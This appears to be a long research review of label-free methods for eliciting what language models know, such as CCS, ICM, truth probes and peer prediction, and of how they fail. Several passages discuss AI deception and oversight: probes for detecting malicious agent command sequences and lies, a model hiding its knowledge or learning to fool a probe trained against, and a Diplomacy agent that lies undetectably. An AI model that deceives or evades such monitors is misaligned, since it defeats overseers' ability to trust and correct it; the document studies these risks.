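| Bootstrapped few-shot | The same, after examples labelled by the model itself | None |
| Random probe | A random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS | A probe trained to give opposite, confident verdicts | None |
| PCA | The direction in which contrast pairs differ most (called CRC-TPC above) | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another | Easy task only |
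| Ceilings | Few-shot examples or a probe with gold labels | The task itself |

ICM is missing because bootstrapping gives labels of similar accuracy for much less computation.

Gold labels still helped the label-free probes in two ways. The researchers chose whichever interpretation of each probe's output scored better, and they took activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems. This help makes the probes' failures more convincing, but using one layer for every task may have hurt them on other tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the layer at which a probe can separate true from false depends on whether the task needs only recall or several steps of reasoning.

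### A professor's opinion

The maths test used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The prompt included the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second, and the model had to judge that claim. The researchers then added one of three distractions, favouring a solution chosen at random. They added a sentence in which someone unsure of the answer reports what a professor said it was, gave one solution odd punctuation, or rewrote one in the past or future tense.

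Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion. With odd punctuation most stayed within 5 points of their original scores, and with a changed tense most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features to the model. This is plausible, but their only measure of salience is the loss of accuracy that salience is supposed to explain.

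A base model also has a decent reason to follow the professor, because professors in ordinary text are usually right about school maths. A model that can't do the sum should treat their answer as evidence. Here the professor was right only about half the time, but the model had no information about that. I don't think this excuses the methods' failure, because an overseer wants the model's own assessment of a solution and gets an opinion that was already in the prompt.

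The experiments with Alice had found the same weakness in probes. In this test it also affected methods that only prompt the model, so it isn't limited to CCS or to methods that use activations.

### Political leaning and toxicity

The researchers added the professor to the data themselves, but two other datasets naturally contain competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for whether it is correct and whether it leans left or right. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. The same was true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for one of the remedies described below.

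The result was similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

Some of the failures on LIAR may reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure of the methods to find it. Checking a politician's claim often takes a specific statistic or voting record, which a model with 8 billion weights may not have stored, while the political leaning is usually plain from the wording. Even if the model lacks the knowledge, the methods still mislead the overseer, because a method that can't judge correctness should give answers close to chance, not sort claims by political leaning. Missing knowledge also can't explain the Civil Comments result, because anyone can see whether a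 comment is sexually explicit by reading it.

This is a more serious problem than random words or an opinionated character in the prompt, because it arose without anyone planting a distraction and even though the prompt named the right concept. Words such as "truthfulness" in the prompt may have helped ICM on its benchmarks, but on these two datasets the wording guided most methods poorly.

### When nearly every answer is the same

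The averages that CCS subtracts take most of the information about truth with them when nearly every claim has the same answer. A formula shows how quickly this happens. In the earlier example, where one activation is 1 higher for a true text and 1 lower for a false one, the variance left across the "Yes" texts when a share s of the claims is correct is

4s(1 − s).

If correct claims are coded as +1 and incorrect ones as −1, the variance of truth is 1 when half of the claims are correct, 0.36 when 90% are, 0.04 when 99% are, and 0 when all of them are. A feature unrelated to truth, such as the length of the text, keeps its full variance. CCS and PCA both favour directions in which the activations vary a lot, so on lopsided data they should find something other than truth.

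The formula gives the same answer for a training set of only correct claims as for one of only incorrect claims, but Canavan and colleagues got different results for the two when they varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did as well as on balanced data or better.

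The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that wrong solutions differ in how wrong they look. The formula gives every wrong solution the same value, but a real model probably represents some as plausible and others as absurd, so its activations would still vary along the direction for truth. Correct solutions may look more alike. Nobody seems to have tested this, and even if it's right, an overseer can't count on a training set with varied mistakes.

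Their other lopsided dataset is closer to a real use. Each item is a sequence of ten computer commands that GPT-4o mini produced while either carrying out a task honestly or trying to download and run a dummy malware file. Filtering left 3,438 sequences, about two-thirds of them safe. The researchers made training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and scored each method by AUROC.

Scores were already low with balanced training data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to other salient features, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a method that sorts by length learns nothing useful. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight model. It never trains on the commands, so their proportions can't affect it. On the smaller model it scored only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75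 there with balanced data.

Remarkably, a probe trained on comparisons between numbers can help spot malware, but an AUROC of 0.87 is too low for a rare threat. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the malicious sequences also flags about 23% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 sequences of which 100 are malicious, that threshold would catch 80 and raise more than 2,200 false alarms.

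Two features of the set-up make the scores harder to interpret. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score well by recognising the weaker model's style. The study also assumes a model without assistant training, but the prompt was laid out as a conversation with an assistant, which may have lowered the scores.

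### Claims without a right answer

Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods detect questions they shouldn't answer by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions a very high score, incorrect ones a very low score, and political claims a score in between.

They measured this with *relative confidence*, which is the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions. If G is the set of scores for maths and P the set of scores for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, then

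relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²].

The table applies the formula to invented scores. In each row, correct maths solutions get a score of 1 and incorrect ones −1.

| Scores for political claims | What the method has done | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | Stayed undecided about politics | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | Treated politics just like maths | 50% |
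| All 1 | Declared every political claim true | 67% |
| All 6 | Mainly separated politics from maths | 5% |

No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. The measure is lenient in one respect, since calling every political claim true would have scored higher than any of the real methods.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. One of the ensembles judged the maths solutions poorly. Bootstrapped prompting judged the maths well but was overconfident about politics, and Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is roughly what one would expect when each round of labels builds on the last. A political outlook makes answers easy to predict from one another, so the labels can settle on one outlook even if none of the answers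 is a matter of fact.

A probe trained with gold labels did much better after the researchers taught it to score political claims at 0.5. This is limited evidence, because the probe could pass simply by recognising political text. The mixture is also artificial, and the researchers say the sharp difference between the two kinds of text caused some of the failures. The test covers only claims with no factual answer. Questions whose answers the model doesn't know may be harder to spot, since they can look exactly like questions it can answer.

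### Ensembles and easy labels

Collin Burns hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that a researcher could list them and pick out the right one. Two of the remedies in the study by Canavan and colleagues are similar. They start with 128 or 256 probes, either random or the leading directions found by PCA, and combine the probes' scores in a weighted sum called an *ensemble*.

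One way to set the weights without labels is to add the probes one at a time, reversing any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the training questions. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but if most of them respond to political leaning, the total will too.

The other way uses the labelled number comparisons. Each probe gets a weight according to how well it does on them:

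weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1).

The candidate probes are trained on unlabelled data and weighted by their AUROC on the labelled easy task, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 counts about 55 times as much as one with 0.55. A third remedy is to train a single probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the hard task and the error on the easy labels.

These remedies helped in some cases. On LIAR, only the ensembles of PCA directions gave answers that matched factual correctness better than political leaning, and on Civil Comments they failed like the rest. On the malicious commands, none of the remedies got above 0.75 with lopsided training data, while the plain easy-to-hard probe on the larger model reached 0.87, so mixing in the unlabelled commands did worse than ignoring them. Mallen and colleagues had similarly found that their CCS probes recovered less when trained on the hard questions as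 well as the easy ones.

The researchers also tried cluster normalization, which in earlier work had repaired much of the damage from Alice's stated opinion. It made no appreciable difference to the damage from the professor's opinion. A likely reason is that Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which sorts the prompts into two clusters, while the professor gives a number that differs for almost every problem.

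### How far easy questions carry

The 0.87 on malicious commands is the best result for easy-to-hard generalization in these tests. Earlier studies disagree about how far training on easy questions can be trusted in general. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of the more hopeful ones. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data often worked about as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models could generalize from easy to hard tasks, while models fine-tuned to write the answers did not necessarily do so.

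Kordi and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the way people had defined "hard", and defined it by what models get wrong. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

They sorted each benchmark into ten groups of increasing difficulty, fine-tuned seven assistant models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The gain shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training sometimes made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark, the largest model improved on easy questions after training on the easiest group, but did progressively worse from the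 middle of the range upward. On GSM8K, training carried over moderately well for Qwen models and hardly at all for Llama models.

This result is a warning for overseers, but the experiment may understate how well elicitation works. Each of the ten groups of GSM8K questions has about 130 questions, which is little to learn from. The models had also been through assistant training, which left less to elicit than in a base model.

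Kordi and colleagues also found that difficulty for models is only weakly related to difficulty for people. They see this as a weakness of earlier studies that used human ratings. But the questions with reliable labels are the ones that people find easy, so human difficulty may be the relevant measure for an overseer. The weak relationship could also help, because the questions that people can check would then include some that models find hard.

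### Newer models

The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on newer models. Several studies from 2026 ran similar tests on related methods, but most of their probes used labels of some kind, so the studies are more relevant to easy-to-hard generalization than to CCS or ICM.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five types of true and false statement in Llama 3.3 70B worked well on the others, but failed to detect sycophantic lying. Probes transferred between ordinary statements and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models. If this holds generally, the base models in the February tests were the easier case. Probes trained on all the types of data at once worked well on each type, which suggests that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss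 it.

The broadest of these trials is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether probes would still rank true answers above false ones. To stop a probe from succeeding just by detecting the character's instructions, they also placed the true and the false answer under the same instructions.

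They then built datasets that each set truth against one other feature. In one, worked examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the character privately believed something false. In a third, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. For example, when the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

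| Probe's training data | Character, same instructions | Likely falsehood | Character's belief | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

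An AUROC near 0.1 means that the probe ranked the false answer above the true one about nine times out of ten. The first probe in the table, an easy-to-hard probe like the one in the February study, was trained on simple facts. On the formatting test, it tracked whether the model had followed instructions. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on that test, and the ninth scored below chance on others. The same failures occurred on both Gemma models and were often worse.

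The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its extra training questions came with instructions to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, its perfect scores on the three constructed datasets aren't surprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confusions. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since the probe had no training on role-play.

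Even so, this remedy requires labels, and someone must first think of the distracting feature. On Gemma 4, the probe that reads replies to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three constructed datasets but scored 0.171 on the characters. Some other feature caused the failure, and the researchers don't know which.

### Failures nobody would see

Researchers found all of these failures by scoring the methods against gold labels. An overseer who uses label-free elicitation because nobody can supply labels can't check the method this way. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. An inadequate method might go unnoticed there until it failed catastrophically.

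Other signs that a method has found a feature other than truth are unreliable. Probes for irrelevant features can also reach a low CCS loss, and CCS and PCA tend to respond to the same features, so neither a low loss nor agreement between methods is reassuring. Confidence was about as high on political claims as on maths. The answers wouldn't look random either, because a method that sorts political statements by leaning gives orderly verdicts, and the overseer may happen to agree with many of them.

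Labels for part of the data don't necessarily help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only in contexts where the model complies with a prescribed answer. Such a probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, yet it passes validation on more data of the same kind. The error shows only in cases where the two differ. In the main experiment, a probe trained with labelled examples of those cases recovered the truth perfectly, so the information was in the activations.

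An overseer could therefore check the method on questions where the likely candidates, such as truth and popular opinion, disagree. This is feasible only for candidates someone has thought of, on questions someone can answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar point about training AI systems for research that is hard to supervise. Training on easier tasks removes the need to evaluate the hard ones only if how the skill carries over is predictable, and confirming that requires getting better at evaluating the hard tasks.

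Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with the difficulties of the intended use, and warn that real tasks may have difficulties their own datasets lack. They note that they tested no methods that fine-tune the model, so ICM's fine-tuning variant and weak-to-strong training might do better. They also did not try stricter kinds of consistency than those in CCS and bootstrapping. They suggest that an overseer could use rough zero-shot labels to balance a lopsided training set, though a salient distraction could corrupt those labels too. None of their models was trying to interfere. A model that wanted to hide what it knew could deliberately make some other feature more prominent than the truth, and these tests don't measure how well the methods would work in that case.

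## Whether the target moves from overseer intent to truth

Training on human labels aims a model at whatever its overseer marks as correct. The most ambitious hope for label-free elicitation is that it aims the model at the truth instead. Written out as an argument, the hope has four premises:

1. The model represents what is true.
2. The search for consistent answers finds that representation and not some other feature.
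3. Nothing from the overseer enters the specification.
4. A system that learns from these answers therefore aims at truth, not at the overseer's wishes.

Burns and colleagues came close to this argument in 2022. They proposed searching for a model's internal beliefs instead of specifying the truth from outside, and concluded that people may not need an external source of correct answers. Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, do not claim the argument's last premise. They present ICM as a way to keep models acting on human intent once people can no longer judge the models' work.

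### Knowledge that never reaches a sentence

The evidence that models represent what is true comes from questions that people can answer, because researchers need gold labels to train and score a probe. Overseers want label-free methods for questions that nobody can answer, and for those questions only arguments support the claim that models represent what is true.

In December 2022, Collin Burns argued that a language model with knowledge beyond any person's would probably represent the truth of a sentence in a simple form, much as current models represent whether a sentence is positive or negative. His example was a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became good enough to predict next year's articles, it would have to contain information about the world that no person has. Burns put the chance of a simple truth representation at about 75–80%, though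 most of that came from the possibility that researchers could easily produce one with a suitable prompt or a change to the training. A commenter who found parts of his reasoning unconvincing still thought it more likely than not, at least for models somewhat beyond human ability.

Burns also described how the premise could fail. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts of its games but doesn't connect them to language. A language model might likewise predict well using knowledge it doesn't apply to the sentences it reads.

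### The verdict of an imagined annotator

The search can also find the wrong feature. A probe for an arbitrary feature can satisfy the CCS loss. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

It would be especially hard to rule out that a model represents what the most reliable authors would say rather than the truth, because the two agree on nearly every question. They differ on the mistakes that reliable authors share, which are the mistakes an overseer would most like a superhuman model to point out. A commenter asked Burns whether a model gains anything from representing the truth that it wouldn't gain from representing what those authors would say. Burns thought it probably doesn't in many settings, with the main exception being a prompt with many very hard questions and their correct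 answers.

Another commenter suggested a stricter consistency test. A feature that rates "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" as true should also rate "the street is wet" as true. A very capable model's own beliefs should pass such tests more often than the beliefs it attributes to other people, because removing contradictions takes computation, and doing this for every character it imitates would bring little benefit. Unlike the CCS loss, this test could rank the model's belief above a superstitious grandmother's. It would probably be worse at distinguishing the model's beliefs from those of the reliable authors, whose views contain few contradictions.

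ICM is more exposed to this problem than CCS. Burns and colleagues read activations because a model that has learned to imitate human text tends to output what people would write, and they criticised earlier consistency methods for relying on outputs, as ICM does. The labelled examples in ICM's prompt look like the work of a single annotator, and the model predicts that annotator's next label. If most of the labels so far are right, the model is imitating an accurate annotator and can use what it learned in training. If the labels instead match a political party's views, it is presumably imitating a supporter of that party.

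### Where people still enter

In most of these experiments, the overseer gives no verdict on any training question. People still make a series of choices, and each can change the result:

| What people choose | Example | What can happen when the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Benchmarks in which each answer is right half of the time | CCS did much worse when every solution in its training set was correct |
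| The task wording | "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" | One probing method went from 66% to 79% accuracy when the prompt warned against common myths |
| The consistency rule | Two different answers cannot both be true | Without its rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca claim the same label |
| Which side counts as true | The reading of a CCS probe that scores better on the test set | The wrong reading turns 90% accuracy into 10% |
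| The layer | The layer where a probe does best | CCS's accuracy on ICM's benchmarks varied a lot from layer to layer |
| The stopping point | The number of search rounds | In a re-test, ICM's labels on Alpaca fell from about 75% accuracy to about 46% as the search went on |
| The labels that judge success | The majority vote of four people | A different judge could prefer a different method |

Some choices, such as the weight α in ICM's score, need no labels. When labels are used to pick the best of k options, the choice carries at most log₂ k bits of information about them. For their CCS baseline, Wen and colleagues reported the best accuracy over all layers and both readings of the probe. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 64 options, or at most 6 bits. Choosing among ten wordings as well would make 640 options, or just over 9 bits. By comparison, the 2,560 gold labels in the maths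 training set could carry up to 2,560 bits.

This measure understates people's influence by putting their contribution near zero. A model that already has a concept of helpfulness doesn't need thousands of verdicts to learn it, because one sentence can indicate which of its concepts to apply.

Keeping the labels out is also difficult. Wen and colleagues found their early results suspiciously close to those of training on real labels. They re-ran the experiment several times on different datasets, ran the search on a copy of the data without the labels, and had a team member reproduce the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even so, Shrivastava and colleagues later found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA depended on the gold labels.

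The third premise is therefore false as stated. A weaker version holds for tasks such as judging maths solutions, where the overseer names the quality to judge and the model judges the individual cases. This removes the overseer's mistakes about particular cases, but also any preference the overseer expressed only through those cases, which can be a serious loss.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built a test around such a preference and designed it to be impossible for their method, ICM. They imagined an overseer who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers used prompts and filtering so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun". That poem counted as the better one. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

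One would expect a score at chance if the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, because the poem it chooses from each pair would then be the one the overseer likes about half the time. If the instruction had asked which poem mentions the sun, the model would presumably have been right nearly every time. Without labels, the overseer can convey this preference only through the wording of the instruction.

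Wen and colleagues explain the result by saying that the preference isn't salient to the model. This is very plausible, but the search may also have failed to reach the sun labels, which might have scored well. Labels that follow the sun rule are easy to predict from one another, because a capable model could probably guess the next one after seeing the sun poem win a few dozen pairs. Labels that always favour the longer poem would be predictable too. Comparing the score of the sun labels with the score of the labels that ICM found would settle this. If the sun labels scored lower, ICM's labels reflect the model's own taste because those labels scored better. If the sun labels scored higher, the search missed them, and other runs might settle on some equally arbitrary rule.

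In either case, ICM can return only concepts the model already has, and a model gets most of its concepts from text people wrote. For example, its idea of a good poem comes from critics, teachers, anthologies and forum arguments. Removing the overseer's labels therefore replaces them with a general opinion formed from all these sources.

A model can learn a concept from people and apply it better than they can, which is the best case for label-free elicitation. For example, ICM was much better than the annotators at picking the blog post written by a man. The model had presumably learned patterns of style from far more text than any annotator has read.

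### Four targets

Whether elicitation moves the target away from the overseer depends on what "the overseer's wishes" means. An overseer's label may differ from the label she would give after more time, evidence and careful thought. That second label may differ from both the model's belief and the truth. The table compares these four targets in five cases.

| Case | What the overseer says | What she would want on reflection | What the model believes | What is true | Which agree |
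|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | Yes, if she shares the misconception | No | Probably no, if it is a capable model, though it also represents the popular answer | No | Reflection and truth, and probably the model |
| Which poem is better, for someone who loves the sun? | The one about the sun | The one about the sun | The one that fits its general idea of a good poem | Nothing beyond her own preference | The overseer's words and her reflection, but not the model |
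| Which blog post did a man write? | Right about 60% of the time | The post that a man wrote | Right about 80% of the time | The gender the author gave | Reflection and truth, and usually the model |
| Which reply is more helpful, by a vote of four people? | One annotator's opinion | Perhaps the majority view | Matches the vote 68% of the time | Unclear, apart from what helps the person who asked | All of them, in part |
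| Should the law protect the right to bear arms? | Her political view | The same view, or a changed one | Many people's opinions, one of which may be more prominent | Disputed, including whether there is a fact at all | None reliably |

The knuckle and gender questions have definite answers, and an overseer who asks them wants the correct ones, so truth and intent do not conflict there. A method that finds the truth on these questions matches what she wants better than her own answers do. For the poems, however, the correct answer is whatever she says, so any independent judgment is a mistake.

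Helpfulness falls in between. The benchmark's right answers come from a vote, so a higher score means better agreement with the voters. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels on Alpaca with the majority of ten labels per item from GPT-4o, an assistant trained heavily on human feedback. A Llama model trained on the GPT-4o labels scored 65.2%, about the same as one trained on single annotators' labels (65.5%) and below one trained on ICM's labels (68.0%). Wen and colleagues suggest that human training data may be limiting the assistant's judgment of helpfulness. If so, a base model's idea of helpfulness is closer to the majority view than the idea an assistant picks up from its raters. The gap is under three points, so the evidence is modest. It also concerns what people generally approve of, so it doesn't show that the model has found some further truth about helpfulness.

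The table also shows what is wrong with the fourth premise. In ordinary training, labels indicate both which quality the model should pursue and whether particular answers have it. In label-free elicitation, the wording of the task specifies the quality, and the model judges which answers have it. An assistant that learns from a reward model for helpfulness will therefore pursue helpfulness, even if all of the reward model's judgments are true. True answers can serve any goal. For example, someone who writes malware also wants to know whether the program works.

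### Asking a capable model what it believes

Burns wanted honest answers from a model that knows more than its overseers, not a system that pursues truth for its own sake. His practical test was whether it would be fine to act as though the answers were true. He argued that human feedback leaves two bad options in that situation. A model that makes only claims people can check is less useful than it could be, and a model that goes further may say false things that people wrongly approve.

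Burns preferred unsupervised methods partly because their success on questions people can answer is some evidence about how they do on questions people can't. A method that uses no human knowledge does the same thing in both cases, whereas human feedback gets worse as the questions get harder. But he added that if current models represent only what a person would say, and a future model also represents its own view, the method would have to choose between the two, and nobody could have tested it on that choice beforehand.

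He suggested two uses for the model's beliefs. In the simpler one, people question the model, read its beliefs from its activations, and decide for themselves what to do. In the more ambitious one, training rewards a text both for looking useful to people and for being correct according to a method like CCS, so intent and truth come from separate sources.

A commenter pointed out a weakness in the ambitious version at the time. A probe relies on incidental facts about how a network stores information, and training against the probe can change those facts. If a model is rewarded whenever the probe reads "true", training can teach the model to say true things, or it can alter the activations so that the probe reads "true" regardless. Burns agreed that his proposal as stated would not withstand such training. He thought that even without it, the proposal could provide something like a trustworthy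 adviser, which would be valuable in itself.

The objection also limits a hope that Burns and colleagues expressed in the 2022 paper. They imagined an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray one another. The agent may learn to lie so well that nobody can tell from its messages, but a probe might still detect an internal representation that it is lying. They argued that unsupervised methods may still work on models that have learned to fool human evaluators, because these methods don't rely on the evaluators. But this holds only as long as the probe's readings don't become part of the reward, since the model would then be under pressure to fool the probe, just as it can be under pressure to fool a person.

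Another commenter proposed a way to use the method without deciding which feature is the model's own belief. Start with cases that are obviously fine. For a new case x, search for the most consistent feature that gives x a different verdict from the obviously fine ones:

alarm(x) = the highest consistency of any feature that rates x differently from the fine cases.

In the vault example, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. A feature for what a person would conclude indicates that all is well, while a feature for the model's belief indicates that the diamond is gone. The alarm goes off because one consistent feature indicates a problem, and nobody needs to know which feature it was. The alarm catches everything the model believes to be bad, provided the search can find that belief.

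The rule's drawback is false alarms, because it rejects a decision if any coherent outlook counts against it. If a model represents the beliefs of political groups, religions and superstitions, at least one of them will count against nearly any important decision. The commenter hoped to exclude the irrelevant outlooks by requiring a feature to be prominent or simple. This brings back the problem of choosing among features, but in an easier form, since the rule only has to keep the model's belief on the list, without identifying which feature it is.

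### Principles that people write

Wen and colleagues propose giving people a larger role. They would combine ICM with *constitutional AI*, a method in which a model judges responses against principles that people have written. For each principle, ICM would label which of two responses follows it better. Those labels would train a reward model, which would then be used to train an assistant. People would check that the model interprets each principle as they meant it, if necessary using techniques for supervising work that is hard to judge.

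Their experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet is a small version of this plan, with one sentence about helpful, harmless and honest outputs in place of a constitution. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes, and the one without human labels learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the two chat categories. The researchers don't explain the difference. The assistant and its label-free reward model may have started with the same standard for a good reply, while the human labels contained preferences that the assistant had to learn from scratch. If so, the speed measures how familiar the target was to the assistant, and not necessarily how well it matched what the overseers intended.

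This plan depends on the check, which works well for the sun poems. An overseer who looked at a dozen of the model's choices would notice at once that it was ignoring the sun, because she knows which poems she likes. But for a principle such as "avoid actions that cause harm in the long run", she can confirm the model's reading only in cases where she can foresee the harm herself. In other cases she relies on easy-to-hard generalization, which is uncertain.

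Burns and Wen are less opposed than their descriptions suggest, because they have different kinds of questions in mind. Burns and colleagues consider only questions with a well-defined answer and leave answers that aren't clear-cut to future work. Bypassing human judgment makes sense for well-defined questions, since their answers don't depend on it. Wen and colleagues also apply their method to qualities like harmlessness, and it is hard to say what those would mean without human judgment.

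### Moral judgments

The idea of a truth that doesn't depend on the overseer is hardest to apply to morality. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, ICM did well on the everyday verdicts of Norm Bank. On the ETHICS questions about duties and justice, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 58% to 80%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from under 80% to 94%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models may already have a substantial part of moral reasoning ability, and that elicitation can bring it out without explicit human supervision.

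What the figures measure depends on where the right answers came from. Norm Bank combines about 1.7 million crowdworker judgments, and its creators released it as a description of what the participants thought, not as a standard for behavior. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short scenarios in ETHICS, and the dataset's creators removed ambiguous ones using thresholds such as agreement among four of five raters. The longer scenarios came from an online forum where users vote on whether somebody behaved badly.

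An accuracy of 94% therefore means that the model's labels agreed with a broad consensus among these people on questions they found easy. This could be because both the model and these people reason well about morality, or because the model has read a great deal of what such people write and can predict their verdicts. The two explanations would give different results only where the consensus is mistaken or where thoughtful people disagree, and the filtering removed most of the disagreement. Predicting a broad consensus may be good enough for a practical overseer. But the consensus is a fact about what people believe, and calling it moral truth requires a further argument that the experiment doesn't provide.

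The test of whether models affirm human rights shows a more direct conflict between targets. It pairs 38 rights with 213 kinds of people and words each statement two ways, as in "women have the right to equal pay" and "women should have the right to equal pay". All the models failed less often with the "should" wording, and Alizadeh and colleagues suggest the models have learned people's aspirations against bias.

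The version without "should" is ambiguous. Many people would accept it as a moral claim for every country, but as a claim about the law it is false in some. A model that rejects it may therefore be describing the world correctly, yet the benchmark counts that answer as an error. ICM's lower failure rate might mean that it led the models to read a factual sentence as an aspiration. If so, a label-free method moved the answers towards what the overseer wants to hear and away from what is literally true, the opposite of what the four-premise argument implies.

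### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Another line of research tries to reward truthful answers without labels instead of searching for a representation. Economists developed *peer prediction* to get honest reports from people whose answers nobody could check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. Peer prediction measures how well different models' answers to the same question predict one another, whereas ICM measures how well one model's labels on different questions do.

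Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant t was to give its answer, first without any help and then after reading the answer of participant s. Participant s earns the improvement:

score of s = log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t).

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong answer doesn't help predict the right one.

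A worked example shows what this rewards. Suppose that in 60% of pairs of models, both believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. In 20% both believe that it doesn't, and in the remaining 20% they disagree. A model that believes the misconception expects the other model to share it with probability 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. If it says so, the expert raises its estimate that the other will answer yes from 0.70 to 0.86, and the expected score is

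0.86 × ln(0.86 / 0.70) + 0.14 × ln(0.14 / 0.30) = 0.07.

The table gives the expected scores for each belief and answer, assuming that the other model answers honestly:

| What the model believes | Score for answering "yes, it causes arthritis" | Score for answering "no, it doesn't" |
|---|---|---|
| It causes arthritis (false) | 0.07 | −0.52 |
| It doesn't (true) | −0.43 | 0.29 |

Each model does best by stating its own belief, even the model with the false belief, which would do worse by giving the correct answer. Of the four targets, peer prediction aims at what the model believes, and it elicits the truth only where that belief is true.

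This agrees with the theory. A classical theorem, which Qiu and colleagues restate, assumes that all participants and experts share the same expectations about how answers go together. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. A second theorem drops the assumption of shared expectations and requires a large and varied pool instead. The numbers m of experts and n of participants must both be at least

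(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L) / ε + A / δ).

I measures how strongly answers depend on one another, L measures how much expectations differ between models, A is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a liar could gain, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I + L = 2, four possible answers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 284 participants and the same number of experts.

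The training experiment was far smaller. Its participants were four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and its only expert was a 135-million-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered accuracy. They then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on a set of about 37,000 questions, half of them used for testing, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly.

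This result is striking for such a weak expert, but two details of the experiment help to explain it. Three of the four participants were not instructed to deceive, so a truthful answer was usually given alongside other truthful answers. The same training also had little effect on ordinary Llama models that had not been trained to deceive, which suggests that it restored answers the model could already give rather than teaching it new ones. Neither theorem quite covers the experiment, because the copies shared their expectations with one another but not with the tiny expert.

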